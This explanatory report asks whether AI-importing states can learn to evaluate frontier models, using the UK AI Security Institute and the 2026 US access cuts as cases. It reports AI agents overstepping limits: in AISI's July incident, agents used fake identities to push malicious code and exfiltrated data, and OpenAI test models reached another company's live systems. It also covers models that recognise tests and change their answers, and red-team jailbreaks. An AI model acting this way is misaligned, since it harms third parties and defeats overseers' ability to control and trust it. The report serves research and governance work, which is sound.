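# Can states that import frontier AI learn to evaluate it themselves?

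## What evaluating a frontier model takes, and what an importing state has to learn

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best. Nearly all such models come from a few American and Chinese companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Moonshot. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites estimates that these two countries control about ninety per cent of the computing power behind frontier systems, and that the cost of the leading edge grows two to three and a half times every year. Most governments will not train such a model. They are importing states, meaning that their administrations and economies rely on frontier models that others develop and control. They might still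 learn to test the models they import.

Developers already test their own models and publish some of the results, but a buyer has reasons to want more. The company that runs the tests also sells the product, and Brundage and colleagues describe internal pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early so a launch can go ahead. The producer's government also has its own interests. In June 2026, an American export order cut off allied states' access to two of Anthropic's models overnight. Tests written in California or London may also miss what goes wrong elsewhere. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which models produced more harmful content in languages with little digital text, a disparity that standard safety evaluations rarely check.

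Governments can still make a reasonable case for leaving testing to others. Testing takes money and scarce specialists, and a hundred governments repeating the same test would waste both. Brundage and colleagues want independent auditors to produce shared assessments so that buyers without deep expertise need not test models themselves. But a government that relies on these assessments needs some of the same skill to tell a careful one from a careless one. That skill is in short supply, and *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) finds that countries have made most progress in setting up institutions and less in technical evaluation and verification.

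### One evaluation, step by step

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. In July 2026 two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published a joint evaluation of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Kimi K3 is open-weight, meaning anyone may download its trained parameters and run it without the developer's help. Woodward and Rogoyski report enough of the results for a reader to follow the work from start to finish.

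Testers begin by choosing a threat, in this case a model that breaks into computer systems. They also need to define the attacker. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) recommends that testers write down in advance how skilled their imagined attacker is and how much time that attacker has, because later choices depend on this. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, assumes a non-expert who sends the model text prompts using ready-made templates. It leaves out AI agents that work alone for long periods, which are what the Kimi K3 test examined. Two scores for "dangerous capability" can therefore describe quite different dangers.

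An evaluator next needs tasks for the model to attempt. The two institutes used ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks from Carnegie Mellon University in which a model must turn a recent flaw in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, into a working attack. They also used a simulated corporate network that an intruder must cross in 32 steps. Building such tasks requires someone who knows how real intrusions unfold and can define success in a way a computer can check. The builder must also keep the answers out of the model's training data, because a model that has seen them can succeed from memory.

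The testers then have to obtain the model. Kimi K3 posed little difficulty, because Moonshot had announced that it would release the parameters by 27 July. Access to the closed American models used for comparison was harder to get, because the institutes ran them with the system-level safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers cannot do.

The fourth step, elicitation, means getting a model to show its full ability. A model given only a bare question may refuse, lose its place or give up on a task it could complete with a command line, better instructions and more time. One developer's safety framework lists the usual methods as prompt engineering, fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) and the use of tools. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave that developer half marks on this point because the developer had not shown that its effort matched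 what a real attacker would put in. Beginners can go wrong here without noticing, because a weak model and a weak tester can produce the same low score. Some models also recognise tests, which makes elicitation harder. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) cites detection rates of up to 80 per cent, with models adjusting their answers accordingly.

The evaluators then score the runs. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, against 24 per cent for the best earlier open-weight model. But it did not achieve the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code on the target, in any of the 41 tasks, while the most capable closed models did so in 20 on average. On the simulated network, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It crossed the whole network in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so in six or seven out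 of ten.

Ten attempts leave wide uncertainty about the true success rate. By the standard exact calculation, one success in ten is compatible with a rate from below 1 per cent to about 45 per cent, and six in ten with a rate from about 26 to 88 per cent, so the ranges overlap. The average step helps because it also uses information from the failed attempts. More runs would narrow the ranges but cost more. The UK's AI Security Institute has released a tool, optstop, that keeps a test running where the uncertainty is high and stops it once an estimate is stable.

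A model's score is easier to interpret alongside the time a human expert would need for the same task. A skilled person would take about twenty hours to cross the network. To set such a baseline, a test team needs people who can do the task themselves, or at least judge how long it should take.

Last, someone has to decide what the result means. *FUSE* treats dangerous capability as a potential, because actual harm also depends on where the model runs, what its user wants and what filters are in place. The simulated network was weakly defended, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had found a few months earlier that the attacks of current models were noisy and fairly easy to detect. Woodward and Rogoyski also caution that the closed models ran without the safeguards their customers encounter, and that Kimi K3's overall score rests on a single benchmark. They conclude that unaided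 intrusion into a weakly defended network is no longer confined to a few closed models. One complete crossing in ten supports that conclusion, but it is much weaker evidence of how reliably an attacker could do this, which a ministry would want to know when deciding how fast to repair its own systems.

### Evaluation, red-teaming and audit

People often confuse these three words. An evaluation measures a model or system. Red-teaming deliberately tries to make one fail or cause harm, so that someone can fix the fault. For example, a tester might spend a week trying to talk a model out of its refusal to help with a poison. A successful attempt proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one proves little, since a more inventive tester might have succeeded. Many evaluations include some red-teaming.

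An audit checks a developer's claims and practices against evidence, including evidence that is not public. Suppose a company says it restricts who can copy its most dangerous model. Questioning the model cannot settle whether this is true, so an auditor needs access records and interviews with staff. Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much the auditor must take on trust. The best current practice reaches only the lowest of their four levels. An audit at the highest level would rule out deliberate deception by the company, but they do not think the top two levels are feasible yet. An importing state can evaluate or red-team any model it can run or rent, but it can audit a company only if the company lets it in or the law requires the company to do so.

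All three kinds of work need people, access, tools, computing and a mandate. Computing sometimes gets the most attention, though it can be the least expensive of these. In March 2026, the National Cyber Security Centre put the cost of one full attempt at a simulated attack at about £65, or £650 for ten. Running a large open-weight model on one's own machines costs more. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which fill about 1.4 terabytes of memory even at half a byte each. But hardware is often not the obstacle. Adan and colleagues describe a study that used fetal ultrasound scans from hospitals in five African countries. The analysis ran on a single consumer-grade graphics card, yet no African institution designed the evaluation or carried out the analysis.

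Tools include the software that runs and scores tests, and the isolated environments in which the tests run. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models, running with reduced safeguards in what the company believed was an isolated test environment, had obtained credentials, found an unknown flaw and reached the live systems of another company, Hugging Face. If OpenAI can misjudge its own test environment, a new institute with a dozen staff should expect to make similar mistakes. The mandate is the authority and lasting budget to choose tests, run them and publish the results. Without legal force behind it, access to models depends on developers' goodwill. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* makes this point about the UK, whose institute tests models before release only for as long as the developers agree.

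### Absorptive capacity

An importing state can draw on methods, test sets and results published by developers, universities and other governments, most of which are free. Economists who study research have long asked how much newcomers gain from such material. Cohen and Levinthal (1989) argued in *Innovation and Learning* that firms do research partly to invent and partly to be able to learn from others. In *Absorptive Capacity* (1990), they described a firm's absorptive capacity as its ability to recognise the value of new outside information, take it in and apply it to commercial ends, and argued that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows.

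Their 1989 model, which Dreyfus, in *Industry Cohesion & Knowledge Sharing*, restates, fits in one line:

z = M + γ(θΣMj + T)

- z is the new knowledge that the firm gains in a given period.
- M is the firm's own investment in research.
- Mj is the investment of another firm, j, and the sign Σ adds up these investments over all the other firms.
- θ (theta) is the share of the others' knowledge that leaks out, from 0 (they keep everything secret) to 1 (all of it becomes public).
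- T is knowledge from outside the industry, for instance from universities and government laboratories.
- γ (gamma) is absorptive capacity: the share of all this outside knowledge that the firm can take in and use, again from 0 to 1.

Importantly, γ rises with M, so a firm's own research both produces discoveries and expands what the firm can understand.

An invented example shows the size of the effect. Two states each have access to 100 units of usable outside knowledge. The first puts in 5 units of its own effort and can absorb a tenth of the outside knowledge (γ = 0.1), so it gains 5 + 0.1 × 100 = 15 units. The second puts in 10 units and can absorb three tenths (γ = 0.3), so it gains 10 + 0.3 × 100 = 40. With 5 more units of effort, the second state gains 25 more units of knowledge, 20 of them from other people's work.

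These numbers somewhat overstate the second state's gain, because in the model each further unit of effort raises γ by less than the one before. Under the formula that Dreyfus uses, a state with γ = 0.1 at 5 units of effort would reach 0.19 at 10 units, for a gain of 29, which is still nearly double. The equation also separates two problems that are easy to confuse. Training can raise a low γ, which comes from unskilled testers, but it cannot raise a low θ, which comes from suppliers keeping their methods secret.

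Cohen and Levinthal draw on the psychology of learning to explain why γ should rise with one's own effort. People store new facts by linking them to old ones, so those who know more remember more and recall it better. In one experiment, students who already knew one programming language, Pascal, learned another, LISP, much more effectively than students who came to LISP as beginners. Brief exposure is not enough, because learners who stop practising one kind of problem before they master it carry little over to the next. Likewise, a tester who has watched a model fail a hacking task because of a badly configured tool will look for that fault in another institute's report, while someone who has only read reports probably will not.

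Cohen and Levinthal tested the idea on 1,719 business units of American manufacturers in the mid-1970s. If firms do research in order to learn, they should do more of it where outside knowledge is plentiful but hard to absorb. The results broadly fit this prediction. Research spending was higher in industries where basic science was more relevant, but not in those where applied science, which is closer to firms' needs, was more relevant. Computer science was an exception, an applied field that went with high spending. Cohen and Levinthal suggested that its rapid advance forced firms to do more research to keep up. The evidence is indirect, since they observed spending and not learning, and it concerns firms. Aghion and Jaravel apply the idea to countries in *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth*. They argue that countries near the frontier gain from each advance, while those with little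 absorptive capacity cannot use it and fall further behind. The invented example shows the same effect. If outside knowledge doubles to 200 units, the first state gains 25 and the second 70, and the gap between them grows from 25 to 45.

A government that waits may find it hard to build this skill later. Cohen and Levinthal use the word "lockout" for what happens when a firm stops investing in a fast-moving field and never catches up, partly because it can no longer tell which developments matter. Similarly, a state without testers may not notice that it needs them. It also cannot simply hire the missing skill, because new technical staff take considerable time to become useful. Much of what they need to know concerns the organisation itself, and their colleagues must know enough to understand what they bring.

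*Absorptive capacity* (Zahra and George, 2002) distinguishes potential capacity, the ability to acquire and assimilate outside knowledge, from realised capacity, the ability to transform and exploit it. An institute whose staff can follow every step of the Kimi K3 test has potential capacity, but the state has realised capacity only if a purchase, a rule or a network defence changes as a result.

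Some of the relevant skill is tacit knowledge, which its holders cannot fully write down and others learn by working beside them. Physicists discovered this when they tried to build lasers from published instructions. In Dreyfus's account, a firm needs to invest very little of its own money to learn from others when all knowledge is written down, but considerable sums when all of it is tacit. Elicitation seems to lie in between, since papers list the methods but seldom convey when a tester should keep trying.

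Vendor lock-in is dependence on one supplier that has become hard to leave. A ministry can become locked in by building its services around one company's model. A test team can too, if its software, free computing credits and training all come from a company whose models it tests. The team may then hesitate to publish a finding that puts its next batch of credits at risk, even if nobody has asked it to keep quiet.

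### Who controls the test

A state can take part in an evaluation and learn very little from it. Adan and colleagues examined who had authority over the design of twelve African evaluation projects, and who controlled their computing, data, money and model access. Only two projects, Sunbird AI in Uganda, which tested speech recognition, and SAfriSenti in South Africa, reached what they call high independence. Both controlled their design and their resources. AfroBench, which covered 64 African languages, had African-led design but ran on credits from two providers, and was only partly independent. Twelve projects are a small sample, and Adan and colleagues concede that the link between control and independence is partly a matter of definition, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. Separating control over design from control over resources is still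 useful, and it leads to five questions that can be asked about any arrangement for testing imported technology.

*Who chose the test?* Whoever picks the threat and the scoring rules decides what counts as a danger, so a state that only translates someone else's questions leaves that decision to them. *Who ran it?* People learn elicitation by running a model themselves, not by receiving a file of its answers. *Who could interpret it?* γ matters here because an official who cannot tell a weak model from a weak test has to accept the tester's word. *Who paid?* A grant that ends after one project can pay for a good study, but seldom for a team that is still there when the next model appears. *Who could stop it?* A developer can withdraw access, a foreign government can forbid the export, and the state's own finance ministry can close the institute.

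For the Kimi K3 test, the first four answers all trace back to the British and American institutes, except for the 41 browser tasks, which came from a university. The fifth answer depends on the model. Moonshot had released Kimi K3's parameters, so nobody could take the model away from a tester who had downloaded them. The closed models it was compared with remained under the control of American companies and of a government that had ordered an end to foreign access to two such models the month before.

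## The UK AI Security Institute: how an importing government built a test team

In June 2023 Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) employed one AI researcher. Within three years its AI Security Institute (AISI) had more than a hundred technical staff and was testing American models before their release. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes the institute as one of the largest and best-funded government efforts of its kind, so it is the natural first case to study.

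### From one researcher to more than a hundred

The institute grew out of a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled that the pace of progress had surprised even them. His government set up a Frontier AI Taskforce, and Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became its chair in June. In November, at a summit at Bletchley Park, Sunak announced that the taskforce would become a permanent AI Safety Institute. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the science secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. He told a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected its focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime (Kyle, 2025).

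AISI recruited quickly. Its *Blog* records that 23 researchers joined between October 2023 and early February 2024, and that by then, about eight months after Hogarth's arrival, the team had begun testing models before release. In AISI's *Fourth progress report* (May 2024), Hogarth reported that the institute had more than 30 technical researchers and that its own AI agents, meaning models equipped with tools and instructions for long tasks, ranked among the top three teams on GAIA, a public benchmark for AI assistants. That is decent evidence of skill in elicitation, since teams on such a benchmark compete largely by getting more out of models that others can also use. The test suites took longer to build, and by November 2024 the institute had spent thousands of staff hours on them.

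The institute has over 100 technical staff, according to DSIT (2026), in its annual report for the year to March, and AISI's *About* page, which lists the policy, operations and strategy teams separately. The New York Times counted roughly 100 employees in May 2026, but that figure probably covers only technical staff, and the whole institute is larger.

The government has put £360 million into the institute, according to The New York Times, and AISI gives its funding as £66 million per financial year. At that rate, the total would last about five and a half years. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, will receive about $10 million this year, roughly a ninth of AISI's annual funding. AISI also has priority access to national supercomputers on which Britain is spending more than £1.5 billion.

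Salaries probably make up less than half of AISI's budget. If 100 technical staff all earned £145,000, the most that AISI pays anyone below its senior leaders, they would cost £14.5 million a year before pensions, less than a quarter of the budget. A state that could afford the testers would still need to pay for computing, secure systems, outside research and managers.

### Whether Britain counts as an importer

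Britain is more a buyer of frontier AI than a producer, even though Google DeepMind has its head office in London. DeepMind belongs to an American company, which decides when its models come out and who may test them. The other models that AISI examines most often are made by OpenAI and Anthropic in California. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, consider it an advantage that the institute is not the product of either AI superpower.

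Britain therefore imports its frontier models, but it can find some of the expertise it needs at home. Geoffrey Irving, who became AISI's chief scientist, came straight from DeepMind. Between them, he and the research director, Chris Summerfield, had led teams at OpenAI, DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Most importing states have no company like DeepMind training and attracting specialists within commuting distance of a ministry. In Cohen and Levinthal's model, Britain started with an unusually high γ, the share of outside knowledge it could absorb.

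### Hiring against the AI companies

The British civil service normally hires through fair and open competition, which is slow. The people AISI wanted were used to starting work about a week after applying. In 2024 the institute took this problem to the Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service hiring. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes the solution, a pilot scheme of "Class Approvals".

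The law already allowed the Commission to exempt an appointment from open competition if the needs of the civil service justified it. Under a class approval, the Commission agrees in advance to a type of post and a set of conditions, and the department can then appoint people who meet them without seeking approval for each one. AISI had to put candidates through several technical and behavioural interviews and report regularly on whom it hired. The Commission first allowed a small number of appointments, raised the limit as it gained confidence in the process, and has since extended the approach to other organisations. Parliament did not have to pass a new law, so the approach should interest other governments, although they would need a regulator with similar discretion.

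The institute gave up permanence to hire quickly. The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* lists 15 appointments to the institute that DSIT reported between April and October 2025, all of them temporary and approved for 24 months. Pay Band 2 is normally a director's grade, but the list includes software and research engineers as well as the heads of testing and alignment. The Commission counts people by salary as well as by rank, so the engineers are probably listed because of their pay. The list excludes staff below that band, so it doesn't show what share of the whole staff is on fixed terms.

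£145,000 (about $195,000) is high pay for a government engineer. Job advertisements split it into a base salary and a "technical talent allowance", which lets the institute pay more than the ordinary scale. AISI's *Careers* page also lists a pension contribution of nearly 29 per cent of the base salary alone. AI companies pay far more. The New York Times reports that many of the staff turned down packages worth millions of dollars, and that some describe their time at the institute as a "tour of duty". Hogarth sold his shares in Anthropic after joining, to avoid a conflict of interest. Investors valued the company at about $4 billion in early 2023 and could soon value it at $900 billion.

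The phrase fits the two-year contracts. People hired on them bring recent knowledge of how the companies work, but the institute keeps only what they pass on.

AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical posts and will sponsor visas. The leader of its red team, Xander Davies, is a 25-year-old American who chose the institute over a job in San Francisco. But some technical posts require security vetting. The usual clearances call for at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest level usually requires ten.

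### Who has left

The most prominent departure is Irving's. In *Reflections on AISI*, he says he is moving back to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons and will start a non-profit for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as intended. He will continue to advise the institute. He formally started in April 2024 and stayed a little over two years, about the length of one of the fixed terms.

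By his account, he spent about 80 per cent of his technical advising on safety cases when he arrived. These are structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting. By the end, he was dividing 80 per cent of his advising among most of the research teams. AISI can recruit another alignment expert, but anyone new will need time to learn what all those teams are doing and where their methods are weak.

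Yarin Gal, an early research director, has also left that post. No attrition rate for the institute appears to be public, and two well-known departures are little evidence of how long an ordinary test engineer stays. Other governments considering the fixed-term model would need that rate more than almost any other figure.

### What the team can do

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it withheld from the public because of its ability to find and exploit security flaws. AISI, the only government body outside the United States with access, published its findings six days after the announcement. The testers may have received the model on a different date, so this interval doesn't measure how long the work took. Still, AISI showed that a government could publish an independent assessment while the country's ministries and banks were still deciding how serious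 the threat was.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports two kinds of test. In the first, a model has to break into a small system and retrieve a hidden string of text. No model could complete the expert-level tasks before April 2025, and Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time. But each task tests only one skill, and a real intruder has to chain dozens of steps.

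AISI had therefore built "The Last Ones", the 32-step simulated corporate network that it later used to test Kimi K3. The model starts with a foothold in the network and must reach a protected database and take the data. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that the designers grouped the steps into nine milestones, which lets them give credit for partial progress, and that the model works through an agent program with standard security tools. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

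| Model | AISI's results reported | Complete crossings | Average steps out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | – |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1 of 10 | 17 |

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports the May results. With ten attempts each, the rise from three crossings to six could be luck. By the exact calculation used earlier for Kimi K3, three in ten is compatible with a true rate of about 7 to 65 per cent. Results on a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", make a real improvement more likely, because the first version of Mythos Preview never completed it and the newer one did so in three attempts out of ten.

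AISI cautioned that the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and that the institute could not say how the model would perform against a well-defended network.

The institute also tracks how fast models are improving. It estimates how long each task in a set of narrower hacking tests would take a human expert, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 that length was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length for the best models was doubling every eight months, which means growth of about 2.8 times a year. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, or growth of about 5.9 times a year. Data from similar work on software tasks by METR, an American non-profit, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months, which makes it less likely that the trend is an accident of AISI's tests.

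The tests then started to become too easy for the best models. Only six tasks in the set would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take twelve. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a tight limit on tokens. A state that had spent 2025 learning to run these tests would have found by the middle of 2026 that the best models' scores barely differed. AISI was already building harder tests with active defences, which it could do because it employed people who had designed the old ones. This is probably the best argument for a standing team over a single well-funded project.

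The institute tests safeguards as a separate line of work. Davies's red team first rewords a forbidden request, then uses software to send thousands of automated prompts. The team recently took about six hours to get past the protections against hacking advice in OpenAI's newest chatbot. CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards 'improving' as systems advance*, which summarises the institute's first trends report, notes that protections are improving but vary between companies, and that testers could still get past those of every system they tried.

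Some of this work has had practical effects, which Zahra and George would count as realised capacity. Companies repair faults that the red team finds, and the National Cyber Security Centre uses the hacking results in its advice to businesses. But AISI shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies. There are good reasons not to publish a working method for getting past a safeguard, but this secrecy leaves other importing states with less to learn from.

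### The incident of July 2026

In late July 2026 AISI was comparing a new simulated network with an existing one, using seven models and 122 runs. It gave the agents open internet access, as a human attacker would have, and switched off the developers' misuse filters. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, disclosed that across ten of the runs agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations.

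In the worst case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it acknowledged that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided because people were alert.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, spread across nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one of its 35 runs. One in five is not a reliable estimate of Mythos 5's normal rate of misbehaviour, because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and reused, and most of the actions trace back to a single line of activity.

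AISI's security staff noticed the behaviour on 28 July, when data began leaving a test machine through an anonymity network, and stopped all the runs within an hour. The behaviour had begun on 25 July. General network monitoring caught it, because nobody had set up a monitor for the evaluation itself.

The institute attributed much of this to its own mistakes. In some runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to treat the task as impossible to solve by legitimate means. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone, since earlier models had not seemed to need that instruction. AISI had also accepted the risk of open internet access with weaker models and had been too slow to reconsider. These errors do not fully explain the behaviour, because some agents behaved the same way with correct instructions.

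Inexperience doesn't explain much either. In March 2026 the institute had published a benchmark of whether agents can break out of their test environments, and in April it reported that an agent inside one had worked out which organisation was running it. Both projects dealt with the barrier around AISI's own systems. In July the agents went out through the internet connection the testers had given them, without trying to break through that barrier.

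AISI paused its most dangerous cyber evaluations. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI tightened control of internet access, began monitoring evaluations while they run and changed how it designs them, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre. By 1 October, about two months after the incident, it was able to resume most of its testing. It also planned an outside review by METR.

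AISI then began to research the failure. In September it published a simulation in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted the same kind of unsanctioned attack more often than earlier OpenAI models had. In October AISI (2026) published a study of why Mythos 5 had acted as it did, and Anthropic did a separate analysis. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested. They disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because their training had improved or because they could tell they were being tested.

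The incident raises the minimum size of a serious institute, at least for hacking tests. AISI had a security team that could spot odd traffic and shut everything down in an hour, and a national cyber agency to call on. A team of a dozen that borrowed the same tests without that protection would put strangers at risk. The incident does not show that governments are unfit to do this work, since OpenAI, with far more money and staff, had lost control of its own test agents the same month.

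### How much of this another state could copy

AISI has shown that a government that builds no frontier models can learn to test them well in about three years. It is less clear whether other importing states could do the same, because Britain had advantages that most of them lack.

London's supply of specialists is the institute's most obvious advantage. A researcher at DeepMind could join without moving house. AISI also recruits abroad, and in 2024 it announced an office in San Francisco to do more of that. Its hiring rules helped too, and other countries could adopt those. But moving to another country for a two-year post at a fraction of one's market salary is a lot to ask, and the field is still centred in California, where Irving has returned. A smaller state could perhaps attract five or ten specialists, which would be enough to check other people's evaluations and run some of its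 own, but not to work on hacking, biology, safeguards and alignment all at once. AISI gives away its testing software, Inspect, and advises other institutes, so newcomers don't have to start from nothing.

Political backing is harder for other states to copy. A prime minister founded the institute, and it had the director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ on its advisory board and a large budget before it had any results to show. After its founder left office, Keir Starmer's government kept it and renamed it. When Andy Burnham's new government disbanded DSIT in July 2026, the crossbench peer Lionel Tarassenko warned that such a reorganisation takes 12 months, or three generations of frontier models, Computer Weekly reported. But in September the new prime minister committed Britain to work towards standards for the most capable systems, and AISI expects to play a key part, according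 to its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). Irving observed that the institute's results had earned it more freedom within government over time. That is encouraging for an institute that survives its first two years, but it doesn't help one whose finance ministry wants to see results before it pays for the staff.

The New York Times reports that AISI's researchers do not receive information about how companies train and build their leading models. AISI, however, says it has "privileged access to their development approaches". Both may be true if companies discuss their general methods but withhold the data and details. For many tests, this lack of information makes little difference. To find out whether a model can cross a simulated network, a tester needs the model, with its filters off, and enough computing power. Irving once thought that most worthwhile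 safety research had to happen inside the companies, but he now calls that view a "bad take". He still thinks some of it goes most smoothly there, such as work that needs full access to the inner workings of the newest models.

The missing information matters more when evaluators want to explain why a model behaves as it does, as in the disagreement with Anthropic over the newer models. The models' good behaviour should continue after release if it comes from better training, but it may not if they behaved well because they recognised a test. Anthropic, which sells the models, has a better chance of settling the matter because it knows exactly what changed in the training.

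AISI also has no power to demand more, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that Parliament would have to legislate to give it one. In October 2025 a peer asked whether the government planned to give the institute binding regulatory functions. Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, answered for the government that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use. So British officials choose and run the tests and can interpret the results, and the British taxpayer pays, but the developers can end the arrangement whenever they like. In practice the US government can end it too, as a 17-day interruption in the autumn of 2026 showed.

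## The access cuts of June and September 2026, and what can be tested without permission

AISI gets its most important models from American companies, which answer to the American government. That government restricted foreign access twice in 2026. In June it issued a legal order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide, and in September it made a request aimed specifically at British testers.

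### The June order

On 2 June the White House published an executive order on advanced AI. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, the order provides for developers to voluntarily show their strongest models to the US government before anyone else. A classified threshold determines which models count. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went to a small number of security partners.

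At 5.21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a directive from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to cut off access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the directive the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model.

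Access returned in stages. On 26 June the government allowed a group of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the group at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. Commerce dropped the licence requirement on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in exchange Anthropic agreed to look for security risks proactively, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity. Foreign partners waited longer for Mythos 5, and Anthropic was still discussing their access with the government on 30 June. AISI was running the model by 25 July, about six weeks after the order, when the incident in its tests began.

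These dates and terms are well documented, but the danger behind the order is not. The letter gave no specifics, and officials said they feared that hostile users could "jailbreak" the models, or get past their safeguards. Most of the detail comes from *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) by Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in the outcome. Anthropic traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave other models the same tasks. Weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model it tried could reproduce the exploit, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. If that is right, the Amazon researchers had found a real gap in the safeguards but no new danger.

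An outside team with a copy of the Amazon report could have checked most of this without using Fable 5, because the other models were still available. AISI knew more than most outsiders because it had attacked Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, alongside American officials and private testers. None of them had found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful help. So Britain could form its own view of the dispute, though Washington still made the decision.

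The two sides also had no agreed way to measure how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each one on four points: how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort an attack then needs, and how easily other people could find it. The Amazon technique would score low on the first point if Anthropic's comparison holds. Anthropic is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It has promised American agencies computing power, help from its staff and earlier access to new models, but has made no such promise to other governments.

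OpenAI was also affected. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that the administration had asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to partners the government approved. It was the first time the US government had made such a request before a launch.

### The September request

Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that on 1 September Anthropic put Fable 5.1 on general sale and gave Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences. This time the partners were all American. Eight days later, Jones's *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had for the first time bypassed AISI before a release. Anthropic said only that it was working with the US government to widen access. IBTimes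 UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) notes that the company neither explained the omission nor connected it with AISI's July findings about Mythos 5. AISI did test OpenAI's new Astra model that same week.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. Politico's sources were a person familiar with the matter and a senior American official, according to Reuters' account in Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026) reports that a British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day, and that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. The American official said that the government wanted to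 secure its own systems first, and that this had been its policy with every new frontier model. AISI's test of Astra seems inconsistent with that policy, unless American agencies had already finished reviewing the model.

By then, the companies had also released Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all on 22 September (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). Anyone could test these models through an ordinary account, but AISI could no longer count on seeing such models before the public did.

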